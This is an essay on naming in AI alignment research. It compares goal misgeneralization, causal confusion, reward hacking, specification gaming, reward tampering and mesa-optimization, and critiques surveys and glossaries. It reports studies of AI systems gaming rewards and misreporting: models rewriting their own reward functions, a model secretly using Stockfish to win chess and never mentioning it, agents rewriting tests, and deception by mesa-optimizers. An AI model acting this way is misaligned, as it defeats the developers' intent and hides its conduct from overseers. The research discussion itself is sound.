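A long 2022 post on the alignment forums about the limits of ever-larger models treats causal confusion as a cause with three possible effects. A confused model may perform badly in new conditions, competently pursue something that no longer brings the intended result, or earn more reward by influencing parts of its surroundings it was not meant to influence. On this account, "causal confusion" describes what the model has got wrong about the world, and "goal misgeneralization" describes one way the error shows. That would explain why the Half-Cheetah and the coin-running agent look so different while having a similar origin.

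A reply, *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence*, objects that losing a skill and pursuing the wrong goal are distinct only within the framework of reinforcement learning. Active inference, a theory that describes both perception and action as ways of making an agent's predictions come true, makes no basic distinction between a reward and a belief, so the two failures are the same. If that is right, the phenomena are closer than Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues allow. But most experimenters work with rewards, and for them the distinction separates cases that look different and carry different risks.

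An excerpt from a master's thesis, also posted on a forum, goes further and calls goal misgeneralization a direct consequence of causal confusion. Its author expects the failure when the misleading feature is easier to learn than the true cause. He sorts the remedies into three kinds: intervening to find the real causes, as de Haan and colleagues did; making the training data more varied, as Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues did; and describing the task more precisely, for instance in ordinary language instead of a single number. The practical gain from joining the literatures is having these remedies in one list. The thesis was never published as a paper, which limits how many people will see it.

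Research has continued under the older name, causal confusion. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) developed a way to find and hide misleading features by changing only the conditions in which a task starts, without asking an expert or measuring reward. Their abstract presents this as a solution to causal confusion and does not use the term "goal misgeneralization". The paper is relevant to researchers looking for remedies to goal misgeneralization, but they would have no obvious way to find it.

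### Renamed ideas in interpretability

The case of causal confusion is fairly small. Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, made a broader accusation about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. In a 2023 series of posts, the "Engineer's Interpretability Sequence", he argued that AI safety researchers in this area had reinvented or renamed several ideas that other researchers already had. Filan (2023) discussed the series with him on a podcast.

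One of Casper's examples was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network as a set of understandable algorithms. He argued that this requires someone to come up with candidate programs, a problem already covered in textbooks on program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. Safety researchers had also written a great deal about "polysemanticity", where one neuron responds to several unrelated things, and "superposition", the idea that networks pack many features into the same neurons. He considered this work very similar to, and in some ways redundant with, existing research on "disentanglement", which means getting networks to represent different factors separately.

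He also blamed the habit of discouraging reading, having often heard senior people tell newcomers to start projects and not spend much time on it. Of the 21 subsections in an interpretability survey he co-wrote, only four drew significantly on work from the safety community. That count shows how much work lay outside the community, but not how much of it anyone repeated.

Commenters raised good objections. One said that separate groups often work on similar ideas under different names, and that the slightly different perspectives can be useful. He asked Casper to name an older paper on disentanglement that made the same points as the newer work with similar experiments. Casper did not name one. He said that the difference in terminology had confused and limited him personally, and that disentanglement research had produced useful methods while the safety community's work on the same goal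 had not. Another commenter defended reinvention, arguing that people don't see all the consequences of what they already know, so describing an old idea afresh can reveal something, and that working it out again teaches skills that reading does not.

By the four conditions, the case of superposition is unproven. Disentanglement methods were public and in use, and de Haan and colleagues, for example, rely on a standard one in their 2019 paper. But a shared goal is weaker evidence of repeated work than a shared phenomenon. Much of the disentanglement literature asks how to train networks whose parts have separate meanings, while superposition is an explanation of why ordinary networks lack such parts. Someone who reads only one of these literatures could miss useful methods without having repeated anybody's work. The comparison with program synthesis is looser still, and one reader thought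 words such as "renaming" were far too strong for it.

The discussion produced one clear case of a missing citation. It concerned causal scrubbing, a method that tests an explanation of a network by replacing the internal signals that the explanation treats as unimportant. A reader thought the method was closely related to a series of papers by Atticus Geiger and others on when a simple model faithfully summarizes a complicated one. Someone from the causal scrubbing team replied that they had known Geiger's work well before writing, considered it different in important ways, and had apparently forgotten to cite it.

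When the evidence is a reference list, it shows only what researchers cited, and they may have read much more. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues, or Shah and colleagues, may have known about causal confusion and thought it a separate subject. If so, the difference in names did not contribute to the omission, although readers still would not learn about the related work from the paper.

Some of the people in this dispute have since worked together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists as co-authors Casper, Geiger and Neel Nanda, a prominent mechanistic interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, along with people from Anthropic, Harvard and MIT. The shared paper shows that these researchers are in contact, but it is little evidence that a student who starts with the word "superposition" will now find the papers on disentanglement.

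### When repeating an experiment is useful

Repeating an experiment can be useful. Shah and colleagues deliberately repeated the coin experiment and credited the original. They used a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, and averaged over ten training runs. Their agent also ran to the end of the level and mostly ignored the coin.

Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels and found that 2 per cent was enough for a large improvement. Shah and colleagues instead let the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of every level, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere. Together the experiments suggest that the failure does not depend on one algorithm and that a little variety of either kind helps a lot in this game. The groups were connected, since Rohin Shah had proposed the term "goal misgeneralization" and advised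 the first team, but the second experiment still tested something the first could not.

Unlike a deliberate replication, a repetition by people who don't know about the original can't have been influenced by the earlier result, so agreement between the two is strong evidence. But this evidence is useful only once someone notices that the experiments belong together, and parallel names make that less likely. Researchers who don't know what has been done also can't choose the variation that would answer an open question, whereas Wen and colleagues did so once they saw that all the earlier experiments involved copying. In the worst case, a second team repeats the original closely, learns nothing further and publishes under another name, so readers count one finding as two separate phenomena.

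Repeating an experiment like this can take little computing. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues report about 30 hours on one graphics processor for each training run. The larger burden is the time people spend modifying the environments, running the trials and writing up the results, which papers rarely record.

### How to measure the work lost

Authors also miss earlier papers that share their vocabulary, so striking examples would not show how much repeated work parallel names have caused. A study could reuse the fair test for missing citations, which compares pairs of similar papers that use the same name for a phenomenon with pairs that use different names. Judges, again without seeing the names, would decide whether the earlier paper in each pair had already answered a question on which the later authors spent substantial effort.

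As an invented example, suppose that 100 pairs of papers use different names for the same phenomenon and 100 pairs use the same name. In the pairs with different names, the later paper omits the earlier one in 50 cases, and in 10 of those the earlier paper had already answered the later one's question. In the pairs with the same name, the figures are 30 and 6. Different names would then be associated with 20 more omissions per 100 pairs but only 4 more cases of repeated work. Quoting only the 50 omissions would greatly exaggerate the loss.

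The study would also have to ask the later authors what they knew. The causal scrubbing exchange shows how much one answer can change the interpretation of a reference list. Authors may remember their reading in a way that flatters them, so it would be better to ask soon after publication, or to look at their saved search histories if they will share them. The most informative question is what they would have done differently if they had read the earlier paper in time. Some would only have cited it, while others might have dropped an experiment or tried an existing remedy before designing their own.

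## When different names mark different problems

Readers who know that one problem can have several names can make the opposite mistake and treat different problems as one. Two April 2026 papers, for example, treat reward hacking and goal misgeneralization as one subject. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, writes that reward hacking is "also termed" specification gaming or goal misgeneralization. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists goal misgeneralization among "synonymous or closely related concepts", along with reward gaming, reward overoptimization, specification gaming and reward tampering. This wording is looser, but the survey does not show which terms are synonyms and which are only related.

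Singha cites Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues for the name "goal misgeneralization", which they say they adopted partly to avoid confusion with reward misspecification. Merging the two terms brings that confusion back.

### Testing the merge against the definitions

In Singha's paper, reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward greatly overrates some action compared with the true reward, so an agent that maximizes the proxy can do badly on the true reward. The survey calls the difference between the two rewards the proxy gap and defines reward hacking as optimization that raises the proxy while lowering the true reward.

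The coin experiment, the best-known example of goal misgeneralization, is not reward hacking under either paper's definition. Both definitions require a gap between what the reward encourages and what the designers wanted. The experiment had no such gap, because the designers wanted the agent to reach the coin, and it earned 10 points for doing so and nothing for anything else.

Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues give a simple way to tell reward exploitation from goal misgeneralization. A system that exploits a misspecified reward behaves in an unintended way but still scores highly on that reward. In goal misgeneralization, the system scores poorly on its training reward because it is pursuing something else. A researcher can therefore calculate what training reward the system would have received for its behaviour in new conditions. A high score for unwanted behaviour points to reward exploitation,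 while a low score points to goal misgeneralization if the system has kept its skills and to a loss of skill if it has not.

This score test needs a threshold for "low". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), which treats reward hacking and goal misgeneralization as separate literatures, notes that the 2022 definition formalizes goal-directedness but not what counts as low reward. This gap hardly matters for an agent that runs past the coin, but it makes a system that earns half the reward it could harder to classify.

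Shah and colleagues distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralization by the training feedback. In specification gaming the feedback is wrong, while in goal misgeneralization it is right but fits more than one goal. *Proof-of-Use* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in research agents, keeps the same distinction. It calls the two failures closely connected, but describes goal misgeneralization as pursuing unintended objectives "despite correct training feedback".

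### One maze with two different rewards

In another experiment by Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues, an agent drawn as a mouse learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner.

Suppose a second team also wants its mouse to find cheese but rewards it for reaching the corner, because that is easier to program. In training the cheese is always in the corner, so both mice learn to go there. Each team then tests its mouse in 100 mazes with the cheese in random places. Both mice reach the corner every time and come across the cheese by accident in 10 mazes.

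| | Mouse rewarded for cheese | Mouse rewarded for the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes in which it finds the cheese | 10 | 10 |
| Mazes in which it earns its training reward | 10 | 100 |
| Failure | Goal misgeneralization | Reward exploitation |
| Remedy | Vary the position of the cheese in training | Reward the cheese, then vary its position |

The two mice look the same to an observer, but the score test distinguishes them, and they need different remedies. The first team's reward is already correct, so rewriting it would not help. If the team moves the cheese out of the corner in enough training mazes, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses reward, and training pushes it towards the cheese. Moving the cheese would not help the second team by itself, because its reward would still reward going to the corner. If that team corrects the reward but leaves the cheese in the corner, it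 ends up with the same problem as the first team. It needs both remedies, which is why Shah and colleagues advise getting the reward right before trying to prevent goal misgeneralization.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied the first team's problem mathematically. Suppose 1 per cent of the training mazes have the cheese away from the corner, and finding it is worth 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns about 0.99 on average, against a possible 1. If training stops once a policy is within 0.02 of the best possible average, it may well stop at this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead train against an adversary that chooses the mazes where the policy has the most regret, meaning the largest shortfall from the best possible reward in that maze:

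regret = best possible reward − reward the policy earns

For the corner-seeking mouse, regret is 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 1 when it is somewhere the mouse never passes. The adversary therefore keeps choosing mazes that expose the wrong goal. A policy that keeps its worst-case regret below a small threshold is provably within that threshold of the best possible reward in any mix of the available mazes. In experiments, training methods based on regret were more robust than ordinary training on random mazes, but they sometimes still produced the wrong goal.

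The proof by Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assumes a reliable reward for the true goal in mazes where that goal and the proxy differ. If the reward is given for reaching the corner, a mouse that goes straight there has zero regret in every maze, so the adversary has no high-regret maze to choose. Their remedy for goal misgeneralization therefore cannot replace fixing the reward.

Singha's method has the opposite limitation. It reduces the weight of a reward when several value estimates disagree about an action or when simulated human raters disagree about its reward. In Singha's tests it cut reward hacking incidents by up to 93.6 per cent. But raters would presumably agree that finding the cheese is good, so in the first team's case the method would have little reason to reduce the reward's weight. The value estimates might disagree in an unfamiliar maze, and Shah and colleagues suggest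 using such disagreement to decide when to consult a person. That would help catch the failure, but giving less weight to a correct reward would not teach the mouse to look for cheese. A reader who took the two names for synonyms would expect more of the method than its tests support.

### What a merged name does to the evidence

Separate names also let reviewers judge the evidence for each problem separately. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found strong evidence for specification gaming, including harm from a healthcare screening program already in use. The program had learned to predict the cost of care. Because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients, it rated them as less sick than White patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. For goal misgeneralization, she found only a few demonstrations, which were open to interpretation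 and not harmful in themselves.

She was judging the evidence as it stood in 2023, but pooling the two would have been a mistake at any time. If both had the same name, the healthcare program would count as evidence that systems with correct rewards still pursue the wrong goal, which it does not show.

This can happen even within reward exploitation. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a later review, puts two studies under the heading "reward hacking" and reports a consistent, weak positive signal from both. Bondarenko and others found specification gaming in reasoning models. Denison and others trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, and found that the models sometimes went on to rewrite their own reward functions. The review's text, but not its heading, makes clear that the studies measure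 "related but distinct phenomena", so their agreement is weaker support than two studies of the same behaviour would give.

### Reward tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralization

Other pairs of names are harder to judge. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes goal misspecification from goal misgeneralization, then states that reward tampering can be thought of as a kind of goal misgeneralization.

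During training, doing what people ask always goes together with a high reward, which is a number stored in the computer's memory. An AI that understood how its training worked might conclude that the number was what mattered, and change it directly once it had the chance. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a bear cub that does tricks for fish. When it grows up and realizes its own strength, it can take the fish from the trainer's hands.

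This matches the account by Shah and colleagues, since correct feedback fits two goals that later lead to different behaviour. But the result of the score test depends on which reward the researcher uses. The reward stored after tampering is as high as possible, while the reward that the original program would have given may be very low. Tampering therefore counts as goal misgeneralization if the AI never had the chance to tamper in training and the researcher scores its behaviour with the original reward. If the AI tampers during training and the altered rewards shape what it learns, the feedback is wrong and the term no longer applies.

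The experiment by Denison and others seems to involve both misspecification and misgeneralization, which Bengio and colleagues accept can occur together. The models had earned reward for gaming simpler tasks, so the feedback was already flawed. Nobody had trained them to rewrite a reward function, but they still did so in under 1 per cent of attempts in the tasks held back for testing.

The usual remedy for goal misgeneralization is also hard to apply to reward tampering. If training included real opportunities to tamper, an agent that tampered would give itself a high reward, and training would reinforce the behaviour. Designers could stage fake opportunities and penalize agents that take them, but the real reward mechanism would still need protection. Bengio and colleagues argue that tampering is the correct conclusion for a capable agent that seeks to maximize its reward. On that view,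 the AI has generalized well from its training, and tampering is a mistake only from the designers' perspective.

### When mesa-optimization and goal misgeneralization coincide

Mesa-optimization occurs when a trained model itself searches for actions that serve its own objective. Its relation to goal misgeneralization depends on what counts as a search.

Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues note that under a broad enough definition of mesa-optimization, goal misgeneralization may be equivalent to misaligned mesa-optimization, in which the model's own objective differs from the intended one. The definition would be broad enough if an optimizer were any system that behaves as though it were pursuing an objective. The coin agent would then qualify, because it competently heads for the end of the level.

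Shah and colleagues define mesa-optimization more narrowly, requiring a search algorithm and an explicitly represented objective inside the model. They call it a type of goal misgeneralization and say that goal misgeneralization can also occur without it. An agent trained to collect coins that had merely learned to keep moving right would be an example. Deciding whether an agent runs a search requires looking inside the network, because its behaviour could be the same either way.

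Neither account covers every case. Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues point out that a mesa-optimizer may have the right objective but pursue it by unwelcome means. For example, a system trained to make accurate predictions might act to make its predictions come true. It would score well on its training reward, so this would not count as goal misgeneralization under the score test. They also warn that mesa-optimization could lead to deception in the training conditions, whereas they define goal misgeneralization as a failure in new conditions. They chose a separate name partly so that their definition would not depend on a notion of optimization.

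Someone looking for early work on goal misgeneralization should also search for "mesa-optimization" and the older terms "optimization daemons", "inner optimizers" and "subsystem reasoning". The terms are not interchangeable, but much of the work that uses them concerns the same worry.

### What a shared name leaves undecided

Two people can agree to use the term "reward hacking" and still disagree about whether a system did it. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment by Dean Valentine with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. According to the prompt, the test measured the model's ability to play chess and beat the best chess algorithms, and only a win would score. Astra had access to Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and used it in all 20 attempts. It won 19 games, drew one, and never mentioned Stockfish in its final answers.

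Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" in the prompt to a short definition saying that the judgements being tested had to come from the model's own thinking. The definition did not mention chess programs. Astra used Stockfish in none of five attempts and lost every game. Hoang next tried 41 versions of the prompt three times each and tested the five most promising in ten new games each. When "own reasoning" replaced "ability", Astra used Stockfish in one game of ten. It never used Stockfish with the three short definitions that mentioned reasoning, but did so in three games with a definition that said only "Your own knowledge".

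The difference between 20 out of 20 and none out of five is too large to put down to chance, but the samples are too small to give a reliable rate. If Astra still used the program in 45 per cent of games under the new prompt, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that it wouldn't use it in any of five games. The experiment also covers only one model and one kind of game, and Hoang ran it through a subscription service without independently checking that this was equivalent to the original set-up.

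Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count an action as specification gaming if it scores highly but the developers or users did not intend it. Winning with Stockfish scored highly, which rules out goal misgeneralization, so the dispute is about intention. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability, and that failing to infer an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking one. Brendan Long, a commenter, replied that people who rely on an AI need to know in advance that it will do what they mean, and can't try every wording to find one that works.

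Hoang asks whether the model understood the rule, while Long asks whether people can depend on the model. Calling the behaviour "reward hacking" doesn't answer either question. An earlier chess study, *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, used "specification gaming" and "hack" for similar behaviour, and it led to much the same argument about whether editing a game file breaks a rule that nobody has stated.

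Clearer instructions can help separate the cases. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that telling models not to exploit particular features of a task substantially reduced specification gaming but did not eliminate it. If the behaviour stops after such an instruction, the original wording may have misled the model, but a misunderstanding is a much less likely explanation if the behaviour continues.

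### The case for one broad name

The best argument for a broad name is that it helps readers find related work. A reader who finds Singha's sentence learns three names and gets a reference for two of them, which is more than many papers offer. A single name for everything would also spare readers the long lists of search terms that parallel names require.

The survey also argues on theoretical grounds that padded answers, sycophancy, fabricated reasoning and tampering with the evaluator all exploit the same gap between a simplified score and what people want. If so, work on any one of them could help with the others, much as Amodei and colleagues argued for their umbrella term in 2016. This is a good reason to group those behaviours, but goal misgeneralization can occur without any such gap.

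Real cases can also be hard to classify. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. If training had included few harmful questions, the model may have learned to give informative answers whatever the request, which would be goal misgeneralization. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred such an answer, in which case the problem was the reward. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that ratings of such answers had been inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues leave the case open.

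Authors should keep the distinction even though they can't always apply it, because it determines what developers should do next. In the goal misgeneralization case, the developers should add harmful questions to the training data. If the raters preferred harmful answers, adding more such questions would make the model worse until the instructions to raters changed.

A term that covers several problems need not be the name of one of them. Hadshar treats specification gaming and goal misgeneralization as two routes to "misalignment", and Bengio and colleagues treat misspecification and misgeneralization as two sources of "misaligned agency". These terms cover both literatures without implying that every misaligned system has exploited its reward. However, "misalignment" has several meanings, so it works better as a survey heading than as a search term.

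### A test for merging names

The examples suggest three questions to ask before treating two names as synonyms. Do the failures have the same cause? Do they look the same in the data, including the score on the training reward? Does the same remedy work for both? If all three answers are yes, there is little benefit in keeping both names.

| Names | Same cause | Same signature in the data | Same remedy | Result |
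|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective robustness failure and goal misgeneralization | Yes | Yes | Yes | Merge |
| Reward hacking and specification gaming, in the broad sense of both | Yes | Yes | Yes | Merge |
| Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization | No | No | No | Keep separate |
| Reward tampering and goal misgeneralization | Sometimes | Depends on which reward one uses | Only in part | Keep separate and cite both |
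| Misaligned mesa-optimization and goal misgeneralization | Depends on the definition | Often, from behaviour alone | Partly | Keep separate and cite both |
| Causal confusion and goal misgeneralization | Often | Not always | Partly | Keep separate and cite both |

Authors who use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" in narrower senses, such as exploitation during training and exploitation after it, should keep the two terms distinct and define each.

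The answers also depend on how finely one divides causes and remedies. Dharna and colleagues use one name for exploiting flawed rewards and exploiting bugs in the environment, although designers usually have to fix the reward in the first case and the environment in the second. Applying the question about remedies strictly would split their category in two, which would help little if researchers can't tell which half ordinary cases belong in.

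Parris uses the name "Semantic Reward Collapse" for training that compresses different kinds of disapproval into one signal, so that a system cannot tell why an answer earned a low score. Parris justifies the new name by arguing that the usual remedy for specification gaming is to refine the objective, whereas this problem may require changing how training represents the different kinds of disapproval. The argument is plausible, but Parris says the phenomenon still needs empirical confirmation. Until experiments can distinguish it from ordinary specification gaming, readers rely on the paper's explicit comparison with the older term to connect the two.

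When it is unclear whether two names describe the same failure, it is safer to keep both and state the suspected relation. Later authors can easily merge two well-labelled sets of results, but they can only separate results published under one name by working out each experiment's training reward, which the paper may not report.

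## Surveys and glossaries that reconnect the literature

Surveys, glossaries and tag pages can distinguish a whole family of names and state how they are related, so a student who knows only one name can look up the rest. An author can do this for two names in a single paper, but that helps only the paper's readers. How much these resources help depends on what their compilers record.

### The steps of a reconnecting survey

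Most surveys collect the papers on a topic and summarize them. If the people writing one know a single name for the topic, they may cover one group of papers and present it as the whole literature. Reconnecting groups that have split takes five steps:

1. Gather the names. For each one, note who introduced it and when.
2. Search for each name separately, much as a careful searcher would, and publish the search terms, databases and dates.
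3. Compare the definitions. Note what each one requires, such as a flawed reward or conditions that differ from training.
4. Map the old names onto one scheme, including the names that fit in several places and those that fit nowhere.
5. Cite work from every group, and mention the name its authors used.

A name missed in the first step will usually be missing from the last, and people who don't compare definitions can easily wrongly merge distinct phenomena when they draw up the scheme.

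### The April 2026 survey of reward hacking

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by a group at Fudan University, comes close to reconnecting the literature on reward exploitation. It cites more than 220 works on chatbots, image generators and agents.

Its introduction gives a reference for each of the five names it treats as synonyms or close relatives of "reward hacking", so a reader who knows one of them can find a source for the others. The list wrongly merges goal misgeneralization with reward hacking. It also omits wireheading and reward corruption, so it doesn't direct people working on those two to the related literature.

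The survey gives no search terms, databases, cut-off date or rule for including papers. Readers who notice that a paper is missing can't tell whether the group excluded it or never found it. They also can't repeat the search a year later to see what has changed.

To define the problem, the survey uses the proxy gap. For a prompt x and an answer y, it is

Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

where r\* is the true reward, meaning what the developers want, and r̃ is the proxy reward that training uses. An invented example has two answers to one question:

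| Answer | True reward | Proxy reward | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Long and padded | 5 | 9 | −4 |

A chatbot that moves from the first answer to the second gains 3 points of proxy reward and loses 3 points of true reward, so it is reward hacking.

The size of the gap means little by itself. A chatbot's reward model usually learns from comparisons between answers, so adding 10 to all its scores would not change its predictions about which answer people prefer, but it would change the two gaps to −8 and −14. The survey describes such scores as uncalibrated. The proxy gap is therefore useful for explaining the idea but unsuitable as a measurement unless both rewards are on the same scale. The definition of reward hacking avoids this problem because it depends only on whether each reward rises or falls.

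The survey doesn't compare the older definitions. It credits Skalse and colleagues with defining reward hacking as cases where optimizing a proxy lowers the true reward, but their formal definition requires only that this be possible. A comparison would have shown this difference, and also that it is a mistake to merge reward hacking with goal misgeneralization.

### Four levels of exploitation

The survey bases its scheme on what it calls the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. People care about many qualities of an answer, such as its truth, tone and safety, but a reward compresses them into one score. Very different answers can then get the same score. For example, a checker that looks only at the final result gives full marks to both a valid proof and a fabricated one. Training pushes the chatbot towards whichever is easier to produce. When developers update the reward model, the chatbot adapts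 to the new version, and the two may end up with the same blind spots.

The scheme sorts behaviours by what the system exploits:

| Level | What the system exploits | Behaviours the survey places there |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Surface traits that tend to accompany high scores | Padding, sycophancy, exaggerated politeness, formatting tricks |
| Representation | Shortcuts that the score cannot tell from real work | Fabricated reasoning, memorized solution patterns, benchmark gaming |
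| Evaluator | Weaknesses of the reward model or judge | Manipulating an AI judge, selective compliance, concealing errors |
| Environment | The tests, tools, logs and sensors used for evaluation | Rewriting tests, reward tampering, misleading a camera |

The fourth level corresponds closely to reward tampering as Everitt and others defined it, and the first three roughly divide up what they called gaming. The evaluator level is a borderline case, because an answer that contains hidden instructions to an AI judge leaves the scoring program unchanged but interferes with the judge's verdict.

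Some names fit more than one level of the scheme. The survey's summary table puts sycophancy at the feature level, but a later section splits it in two. A chatbot that adds "you're right" to everything is exploiting a surface feature, while one that argues for the user's mistaken belief and leaves out the evidence against it is working at the representation level. The distinction is useful because, according to the survey, simple penalties can fix only the first kind.

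The survey assigns no level to reward overoptimization or goal misgeneralization. It treats overoptimization as the combined result of padding, sycophancy and fabricated reasoning as training continues, which fits the older use of the word for a matter of degree. It mentions goal misgeneralization again only as a related literature.

The survey's introduction uses "reward tampering" and "specification gaming" as near-synonyms of "reward hacking". Later, the survey lists reward tampering as one item at the fourth level, and one passage uses "specification gaming" for the milder behaviour that can lead to tampering. Someone who reads only the introduction will learn a broader sense of both terms than the rest of the survey uses.

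The levels are sometimes hard to apply. A programming agent may write a test's expected outputs into its code without solving the problem. The survey calls this environment-level exploitation and explains that the agent is optimizing the verifier, but its own table lists verifiers at the evaluator level. Two readers might well classify this case differently.

The survey's most useful connections are to work on problems whose names don't suggest reward hacking. One is the "Janus problem" in AI generation of 3D objects, where an object has several front faces. The survey counts this as exploitation of the evaluator, because the generator is scored only on flat images. In another, a model that should mark where an object is in a picture draws a box around the entire picture, which raises its hit rate. In a third, "tool-call hacking", an agent calls a search tool as required and then guesses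 the answer. A keyword search for "reward hacking" would probably miss much of this work.

But a survey this broad can merge phenomena that are actually different. It also includes mode collapse, in which an image generator repeatedly produces nearly the same picture, and cites an analysis suggesting that pure reward maximization leads to this anyway. Even if the reward scored each picture perfectly, the generator could still settle on the one best picture. That is reward hacking only if the designers also wanted variety and the reward left it out.

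The survey's section on detection gives another reason to keep the individual names. It explains that no standard benchmark covers the whole family because the behaviours leave different traces. A bias towards long answers shows up inside the reward model, while tampering with tests shows up in what an agent does. Judged by the three questions about cause, signature and remedy, the behaviours share a cause but not a signature. This supports covering them all in one survey while keeping separate search terms for each.

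### Citing across the groups, and slips in the trail

The survey's strongest feature is its reference list, which includes Amodei and colleagues on reward hacking, the DeepMind post on specification gaming, the 2022 coin experiments, Everitt and others on reward tampering, and two papers on overoptimization. The two 2026 papers that shared only one reference, Wang and Huang's and *Terminal Wrench*, each omitted some of these works. For the paper by Skalse and colleagues, the list uses the conference title, "reward gaming", and the text also discusses it under "reward hacking", so a reader can learn that both names lead to the same paper.

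The survey gives the wrong reference number for the work by Denison and others, who trained language models on tasks that were increasingly easy to game. It cites number 21, a paper by Bowman and others on supervising capable models, instead of number 20. A reader who notices the mismatch can still find the right paper by Denison's name.

### Surveys with other aims

Lilian Weng's November 2024 review, a long blog post on reward hacking, is partly a history. It lists the names in the order people introduced them, with a source for each, so a reader can tell which terms were available to writers in a given year. A history doesn't have to decide how the names relate. Weng's list also includes objective robustness and goal misgeneralization. The Fudan group cites her review, though for another point, and may have taken the merge from it, but the merge could equally have come from elsewhere.

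In 2023 Yohan John and colleagues argued that brains, companies and evolving animals can all go wrong by optimizing an imperfect proxy, and they named this "proxy failure". Their paper can lead an AI researcher from Goodhart's law to neuroscience and the study of animal signals, which no survey of language models would cover. However, it also added another term to search for, one very similar to "proxy gaming".

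The general alignment survey by Jiaming Ji and colleagues, which has gone through several versions since 2023, discusses reward hacking and goal misgeneralization as two separate ways for alignment to fail. It covers the whole field and can't give either much space, but it presents both names together and explains the difference. For a reader who knows only one, that may be more useful than a long survey of a single family.

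A forum post, *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, groups works by the definition they assume, whatever name they use. One definition, which amounts to the score test, requires that the undesired behaviour score highly on the reward that trained the model. An example is flattery from a chatbot whose reward model scored flattery higher than the developers intended. Papers that all use the term "reward hacking" can end up in different groups, which a list of synonyms would not show.

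### How surveys add to the problem

A survey meant to reduce the number of names can add new ones. The Fudan survey introduces "survivor features" for the surface traits that still affect the score after compression, and "evaluator modeling" for a model's attention to how people are testing it. Survivor features are part of the survey's own theory, so a new term is reasonable. "Evaluator modeling" is harder to justify, because the survey also discusses other researchers' work on "test awareness", which is at least closely related, and doesn't explain how the two terms differ.

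A survey can spread a mistake further than an ordinary paper. Later authors may cite it for the claim that two terms are synonyms without checking the original definitions. Readers who then see the claim in several papers might mistake the repetition for independent agreement. They can check by tracing each paper's citation for the claim and counting the separate sources.

Surveys also go out of date. The Fudan survey appeared in April 2026, so it can't include the collection of stories that Dharna and colleagues published that August. The survey's title page links to an online repository, and a list there is easier to extend than a finished paper. But a repository goes out of date too if nobody maintains it, so readers need to see when it was last updated.

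### What a glossary entry should record

Surveys are long, and a student who comes across a strange word usually wants one entry. A good entry records more than a definition. For goal misgeneralization, it might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Preferred term | Goal misgeneralization |
| Aliases | Objective robustness failure |
| Overlapping names | Misaligned mesa-optimization, inner misalignment, causal confusion |
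| Broader term | Misalignment |
| Different problem, often confused with it | Reward hacking |
| Papers to start from | Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues; Shah and colleagues |
| Last checked | October 2026 |

The glossary files everything under the preferred term. Each alias should redirect to the main entry. Otherwise, two pages can develop under different names, with different readers and links. The broader term leads to the wider subject, and the line about confusion helps prevent readers from merging distinct concepts. Each overlapping name needs a sentence explaining how it differs, because readers may take a bare list of names as synonyms.

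A definition alone does not reconnect the literature. A reader who looks up "specification gaming" and finds only a definition won't learn that much of the relevant work is about "reward hacking", or which paper to read first.

### The inner-alignment tag

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, its sister site for alignment research, let users attach tags to posts. Each tag has a page with a description that users can edit and a list of the posts that carry the tag, so a tag can connect a term to what people have written about it.

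"Inner alignment" is the problem of ensuring that a trained model that is itself an optimizer has the objective it was trained on. An editor of the Alignment Forum's *Inner Alignment* page added a section explaining that some researchers use "goal misgeneralization" as a synonym for inner misalignment, while others consider it only one type. In their next edit, they removed the section and presented goal misgeneralization as an example of an inner alignment failure.

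LessWrong's *Inner Alignment* still took that position in October 2026. The newer text is tidier and avoids encouraging a merge that many researchers reject. But it no longer includes the warning that some authors use the two terms interchangeably, which is what someone searching older posts most needs to know. The entry could record that usage without endorsing it. The page now lists no aliases, and the five related tags at the end leave out goal misgeneralization, although the description has a whole paragraph on it.

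An ordinary post can also record the different names for a phenomenon. *Levels of goals and alignment* explains one sense of inner misalignment with the example of a mouse that runs to the corner of a maze, and notes that people commonly call this "goal misgeneralization" or "objective robustness failure". The note helps only readers who find the post.

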